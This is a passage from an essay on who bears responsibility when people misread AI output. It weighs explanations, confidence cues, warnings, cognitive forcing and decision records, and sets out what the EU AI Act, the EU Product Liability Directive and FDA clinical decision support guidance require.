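Adding detail doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people deal with a chatbot's errors. They report that explanations can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas people rely less on wrong answers that cite sources or contain noticeable inconsistencies.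 They suggest that a source makes checking cheaper, while an explanation may only make the answer feel complete. (Explanations that only seem to help are also the ones that worried Lima and colleagues.)

The most useful detail may be very short. In Fargo, detectives thought that a facial recognition search had used surveillance photographs of the suspect. Adding the line "Image searched: photograph on ID card" would have taken almost no effort and would have corrected this mistake. If the detectives had ignored the line, they would have been harder to excuse.

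### How sure a chatbot sounds

A chatbot can sound equally confident in answers that are likely right and answers that are likely wrong. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, but users expect 85 to be right because every answer sounds confident. The users' confidence is then 15 percentage points too high.

Suppose also that the model's internal confidence estimates separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Confidence is low for 40 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and high for the other 60, of which 10 are wrong. A user has time to check 40 answers. If the chatbot flags the low-confidence answers, she checks those and finds 20 errors. If every answer sounds equally confident, she picks 40 at random and can expect to find 12. She checks the same number either way, so the difference comes from the designer's choice about whether to show the model's confidence.

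Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that highlighting uncertain passages or adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" helped people rely on the answers appropriately in some studies but not in others. These methods also depend on the model's confidence estimates being good. If its worst answers get high confidence scores, users will check the wrong ones.

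Tone can also affect how responsible people feel. Sim and Choo report that volunteers who support others with mental health problems tried AI suggestions for what to say. When the suggestions seemed prescriptive or overly confident, the volunteers described responsibility as subtly moving away from them. They were no less responsible, since they could still reject a suggestion, but a designer who hears about this feeling in testing has a reason to change the tone.

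### General warnings

Companies like general warnings because they are easy to add, but Blanchard and colleagues conclude that these have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one study, a warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't affect whether medical students took the chatbot's diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims. Making people suspicious isn't enough, because they may still not check the output, or may check it and miss the error.

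Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short advisory texts on finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one at the top, in small type at the end or in bold at the end. Placement did not significantly change how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But they rated the disclaimer's influence at an average of 3.12 out of 5 even for texts that had none, so the question can't have measured influence very well. Todkar also suggests that disclaimers can increase trust by making an AI seem honest about its limits. This is based on comments from participants, including one who said the disclaimer had made them more confident.

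Specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study of three kinds of task in which people were better at detecting an AI's errors and relied on it more appropriately after reading where it tended to fail. A radiologist who reads "this software often flags harmless nodules with smooth edges" knows which flags to doubt. If she ignores the warning, the vendor can fairly say it gave her the information she needed.

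### Deciding before seeing the advice

Making users judge a case before they see the AI's answer is a form of cognitive forcing. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in tasks with a single decision, such methods have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But in a study of 373 people deciding whether psychiatric patients were at risk of becoming violent, three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, and they did especially badly with people who don't enjoy thinking hard. That task resembles bail decisions more than most laboratory tasks do, so the result deserves extra weight.

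*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a gentler method. Users who rated their trust in an AI above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before they could answer. They relied on it less when it was wrong, and their decisions improved. For users whose trust was below 5, the system displayed "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before giving its recommendation, but this didn't make them more willing to follow good advice.

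This difference matters in court, because field studies have found little over-reliance on risk tools there. A judge who already overrides a good tool on hunches might override it even more if she had to commit to her hunch first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also notes that the most effective forcing methods in earlier research often frustrated users.

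If forcing works, the user is more responsible for the decision, because she has thought about the case herself and can compare her judgment with the software's output. But the software can't give her time to do this. Costa had twenty seconds for each scan, and a screen that required her to enter her opinion first would have used up most of them.

### Records of what users saw and decided

A record usually comes too late to inform the user, but it can help others work out who made a mistake. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must record events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs aren't enough, because they typically cover inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, while many serious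 failures come from confusion about people's roles or from how they delegate and oversee the work.

A typical log of the bail case might have two entries, "high risk" at 10:02 and "detained" at 10:04. It wouldn't show whether the judge thought the man was violent, feared a bad headline or never looked at the report. A more useful record would contain the screen she saw, what she took "high risk" to mean, her decision and her main reason. If she took it to mean "likely to hurt someone", a reviewer would know that she had misread the label. If thirty judges misread it the same way, that would be good evidence that the label is misleading.

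The court would need to ask the judge for a reason both when she follows the advice and when she departs from it. Otherwise, following it could become the easier choice, as it may have in Kentucky. To save time, the court might ask these questions in every tenth case. A judge may be wrong about her own reasons, but she can usually say what she thought a word meant.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

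An EU law on defective products comes close to the argument for designers' responsibility, although it does not require proof of blame. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (EUR-Lex, 2024) applies to products that companies first put on the EU market from 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. Under its recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), this includes AI systems and software that people use over the internet. The Third Circuit had held that the PSA was not a product under New Jersey law.

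A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its presentation, its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a vendor whose display regularly misleads radiologists could not rely on a warning in the manual to avoid liability.

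The Directive also deals with the user's intervening choice. If a defect and another person's mistake together cause the harm, the manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same. It may fall only if the victim, or someone the victim is responsible for, was at fault. Contracts can't limit this liability.

These rules could produce very different results for the people in the earlier examples. The table shows how, assuming that each lives in the EU, the software is new and its presentation was defective.

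| Victim | Harm | Does the Directive cover it? | Effect of the misreading on the manufacturer's liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt's patient | Loss of part of a lung | Yes | None, because Brandt made the mistake |
| The man who took a chatbot's advice to get urgent care for a routine disclaimer | Injury from a blood clot | Perhaps | May reduce it, if he was negligent |
| Helen | Loss of a job | No | None, because there is no liability to reduce |

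The second case is uncertain because information is not a product under the Directive's recitals. A chatbot is software, but a court might treat its answer as information, like a passage in an e-book. Helen's loss falls outside the Directive, which covers death, personal injury, and damage to property or private data, but not financial loss or discrimination on their own.

In bail cases, the limits on the kinds of harm covered could expose a developer to more liability for mistaken releases than for mistaken detentions. If a defective risk tool led a judge to release someone who then killed a person, the victim's family could have a claim. But if it led her to jail a man who posed no danger, he could not claim for his lost liberty or job unless the detention damaged his health. A developer worried about claims from victims' families would have a reason to lower its cut-off for "high risk",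 which would add to the pressure judges already feel to detain.

Victims normally have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. The link can be hard to prove because a particular user might have made the mistake even without the defect. Under the Directive, courts therefore presume that a proven defect caused the harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm, though the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. Courts also presume a defect if the law required the product to keep logs and it had no means of doing so.

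The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for AI liability rules again. A centre-right member who had led work on simplifying the EU's AI rules replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the Act mainly sets obligations for companies, and someone like Helen also needs a way to recover what she lost. For now, she would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

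### What developers must tell deployers

Article 13 of the AI Act covers what developers must tell deployers. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 13*, developers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They must also provide instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which using or misusing it could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Where applicable, the instructions must also explain how to interpret the output. These rules will apply from the same dates as the oversight duties in Article 14.

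A developer that follows Article 13 must consider foreseeable misreadings and write some of them down. If a misreading on that list later hurts someone, the developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected it. Leaving out an obvious misreading to protect itself could also break the rule.

The weak point is that the instructions go to the deployer, which is usually an organisation. A hospital could receive a clear table of error rates and leave it in the purchasing department, so Brandt would still see only the number 80. The vendor would have met Article 13's requirements for instructions, and the hospital would be responsible for not passing them on. A vendor could avoid this problem by putting "40 in 100 were cancer" on the screen next to the score.

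### Recommendations that a doctor can review

In the United States, a design that lets doctors check a recommendation can exempt software from regulation as a medical device. Congress created the exemption in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) clarifies it. Under the version dated 29 January, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals from the body. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms or published studies. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing her judgement. She must also be able to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

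To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, and on which patients. The software should also alert the doctor to missing or unexpected data for the current patient. Baum and colleagues want users to have this kind of information.

The FDA does not exempt software for urgent decisions from device regulation, because doctors are unlikely to have time to review the output and because automation bias increases under time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. The agency's examples indicate that a program predicting a patient's future risk of heart problems can be exempt, but not one predicting that risk for the next 24 hours.

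The exemption gives developers a good reason to make recommendations checkable. It also leaves the doctor as the main safeguard, without the regulator examining the product first. That is fair if she can review the recommendation, but the test is whether the software is intended to let her do so, and her employer may prevent it. Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic and lists reasons that take three minutes to check. If a hospital gives its doctors one minute per prescription, they can't do the review, even though the decision isn't urgent and the developer did everything right. The hospital is then mostly responsible for the unchecked prescriptions.

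The lung software would be a medical device however clearly it explained its scores, because it analyses images. Software that gives recommendations to patients instead of professionals would also be a medical device, however clearly it explained them. The FDA therefore doesn't assume that a patient can check medical advice as a doctor can.

### Terms of use and sales claims

Some companies use their terms to make customers bear the risk. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear any losses caused by its AI agent. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't change that, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses, but it would override a similar term about physical injury.

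A company may also warn users against a use that its advertising encourages. Suppose a chatbot's terms exclude medical decisions and its screen says that it can make mistakes, but an advertisement shows a mother asking it whether her feverish son needs a doctor. The misreading is easy to foresee because the company has encouraged it. The AI Act's definition of a system's intended purpose covers promotional and sales materials as well as instructions, so a company can't define the purpose of a high-risk system in the small print alone. In the United States, the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* gives similar advice about health software, where marketing still affects whether the FDA will treat a product as a device.

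How much a warning should count also depends on who reads it. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The customer had little reason to check one part of the website against another. Courts have also punished lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI had invented. Those lawyers had a professional duty to check their citations, which they would have had even without the software's warning.
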